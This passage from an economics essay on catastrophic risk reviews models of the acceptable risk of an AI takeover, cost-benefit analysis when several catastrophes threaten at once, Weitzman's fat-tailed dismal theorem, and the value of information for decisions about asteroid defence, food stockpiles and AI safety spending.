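Growiec and Prettner consider a risk aversion of 1.5 realistic, which makes 0.28% their main result. (One passage in the paper misprints it as 0.0028%.) Every median in the surveys of AI researchers is far above 0.28% and far below 45%. An official who accepts one of those medians would therefore reject the takeover with a risk aversion of 1.5 and accept it with a risk aversion of 1, so a more precise estimate of the danger wouldn't settle the decision.

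The planner can also consider a takeover that leads to certain extinction at a later date. With a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner accepts this if extinction comes at least 196 years after the takeover. The two results are closely related, because discounting at 3% a year for 196 years reduces the weight of a future loss to about 0.28% of its original value. A planner who cared more about distant generations would require a much later date.

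The growth rate has little effect on the highest acceptable risk. With a risk aversion of 1.5, that risk is 0.11% if AI raises growth to 5% a year and 0.30% if it raises growth to 40%. Even unlimited wealth on the first day would justify a risk of only about 0.36%, because in the model, people today already have more than 99% of the greatest welfare they could ever reach.

This near-perfect starting point comes from an assumption about today's consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the lowest level at which a person can survive, where welfare is zero. They don't state today's multiple, but their results imply that it is about 47,000. For someone who consumes $47,000 a year, the survival level would be $1 a year, which is far too low. If it were $470 a year, the multiple would be 100 and the highest acceptable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 6%. The choice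 would then depend on whether the true risk was closer to 5% or 10%, so better estimates would matter.

The model also leaves out longer lives, the benefit that made large risks acceptable in Jones's paper. Growiec and Prettner agree that counting lower mortality from other causes would make the gamble more attractive. They add that AI could raise the danger from other causes, for example by designing pathogens.

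They also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to make a takeover completely safe. If the takeover carries a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption at all the growth and discount rates they consider. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 25%. By the same formula, the planner would give up about 19% to remove the immediate 1% risk if it were the only one.

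These figures assume a risk aversion of 1. A planner with that risk aversion would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction, so the 0.28% limit and the 10% payment apply to planners with different attitudes to risk. With a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would give up almost all consumption to remove the danger.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety. But a willingness to pay 10% of consumption for complete safety doesn't mean anyone can supply it at that price. Their calculation has no equivalent of Jones's effectiveness term, so a government can't use it to decide how much to spend.

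### Several catastrophes at once

Payments of 10% or 20% of consumption cause a further problem when a government faces more than one danger. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that several projects can each pass a cost-benefit test even though a government shouldn't carry out all of them.

In one of their examples, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless prevented, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption now and 35% at that date. Risk aversion is 2, so welfare in each period is minus one divided by consumption, and a total closer to zero is better.

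| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because people would pay up to 40% of consumption to prevent one catastrophe while the other still threatens them. But preventing both is worse than preventing only one. After paying for the first project, people are poorer now and can expect to be better off later, so they would pay only 33% of their remaining consumption for the second, which costs 35%.

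A second potential catastrophe also makes the first one more worth preventing. People would pay 33% to remove the first danger if it were the only one, but 40% if the other danger remained, because they would expect to be poorer and would miss the lost consumption more. Martin and Pindyck note that this effect requires a risk aversion above 1.

Ranking projects by their individual merits and working down the list can also lead to the wrong selection. In another of their examples, with three catastrophes, preventing the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost. A government that could prevent only one should choose the first, but if it can prevent more than one, the best plan is to prevent only the other two.

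This is a serious problem for budgets like those in Jones's table. Three programmes that each took 15.8% of the income left by the others would use about 40% of the total. It makes almost no difference to Shulman and Thornley's package, which costs a little over 0.1% of American output a year. Paying for the package's nuclear measures hardly changes what people can afford for its AI measures, so an analyst can judge them separately.

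### Fat tails

The examples so far have a definite worst case. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman analyzed losses without one and derived what he called the dismal theorem. He assumed that losses have a fat-tailed distribution, in which probability falls only slowly as losses grow. He also assumed that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach ruin. Under those conditions, the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost everything they have now for protection later. Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid, because a few observations can't rule out extreme outcomes.

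A simplified example shows where the infinity comes from. Suppose there is a 99% chance that consumption stays the same, and a 1% chance of a catastrophe that leaves only a fraction of it, with every fraction between 0 and 1 equally likely. With a risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone left with a hundredth. The value today of a guaranteed extra dollar after the event, before discounting, then depends on how far consumption can fall:

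| Lowest possible consumption, share of today's | Value of the extra dollar |
|---|---|
| 1% | About $3 |
| 0.1% | About $21 |
| 0.01% | About $201 |
| No minimum | Infinite |

The usual reply is that losses are limited, because people can't lose more than everything they have and they put a finite value on their lives. Assuming that some minimum above zero always remains does keep the answer finite. But no data could show which minimum is right, and lowering it from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the answer by seven. That whole difference comes from outcomes with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000.

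Shulman and Thornley largely avoid this difficulty because they put a fixed dollar value on each life and count only Americans. No catastrophe can kill more than 330 million of them, so at $7 million each the loss can't exceed $2.3 quadrillion. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth at most $2.3 trillion before discounting, however fat the tail is. An analyst who also counts future generations has no natural limit on the loss and has to choose one.

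Even with a limit on deaths, the largest events can account for most of the expected deaths. If epidemics last a year, cutting off Marani and colleagues' curve at 8 billion deaths gives nearly four times as many expected deaths as cutting it off at 100 million, so most of the expected deaths under the higher limit come from pandemics larger than any on record.

### When a better estimate is worth buying

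A government that is unsure about a probability can pay for research before it decides. The most it should pay is the expected value of perfect information, which is how much better it would do on average if it learned the truth before choosing than if it made the best choice now.

Shulman and Thornley's package, for example, costs $400 billion and, on their cautious inputs, brings a benefit of $646 billion if it cuts the risk by 0.1pp. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the cut would be 0.1pp or only 0.03pp, which would bring a benefit of $194 billion. The average benefit is $420 billion, so buying the package now gives an expected gain of $20 billion. If the official could learn the size of the cut first, they would buy the package only if the cut were 0.1pp, for an expected gain of $123 billion. Perfect information is therefore worth the difference, $103 billion.

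Now suppose the lower possibility is 0.07pp. The package would then bring at least $452 billion, and the official should buy it either way. Perfect information would be worth nothing, because it could not change the decision.

The same research can affect one decision and not another. Learning whether the risk from AI this decade is 3% or 10% wouldn't affect whether to spend $10 billion on AI safety, if the spending removes at least a hundredth of the risk. But in Jones's model with the corrected cost, raising the risk from 3% to 10% raises the best budget from about 3% of GDP to about 16%.

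*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) applies the idea to global catastrophic risks (GCRs). It compares a $7.5 billion programme to track asteroids and deflect dangerous ones with a $1.8 trillion stockpile that would feed all of humanity for a year, which could help after an asteroid or comet impact or a nuclear war. Barrett ranks these measures by how much they reduce the yearly probability of catastrophe per dollar. He avoids putting a price on lives because published values for preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity, with Weitzman's work among the sources for the upper end.

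Asteroid tracking reduces the risk about 20 times as much per dollar as the food stockpile if the analysis leaves out nuclear war, but the stockpile does about two and a half times as well as tracking if nuclear war is included. Barrett gives nuclear war a yearly probability of between 0% and 0.1%, most likely 0.01%. On his average figures, the stockpile is the better buy when that probability is above about 0.014%. Ord's estimate of 5% a century is about 0.05% a year, so research on nuclear war would change the choice of an official who starts from an estimate like Ord's only if it lowered that estimate by nearly three-quarters.

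Barrett calculates that perfect information about all the uncertain inputs is worth $2 billion if nuclear war is included and $400 million if it is excluded. The second figure is surprisingly high, because without nuclear war the stockpile has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the better measure. His formula differs from the standard one and can give research a positive value even when the research doesn't change the choice. Under the standard formula, information that almost never changes the choice would probably be worth much less than $400 million.

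Barrett describes the inputs as purely illustrative, so neither figure shows how much to spend on real research. No study can deliver perfect information, so its value is an upper limit on what research is worth. A government also doesn't have to choose between the two measures. The food stockpile costs 240 times as much as asteroid tracking, so a government that could afford the stockpile could add the tracking for less than half a per cent more.
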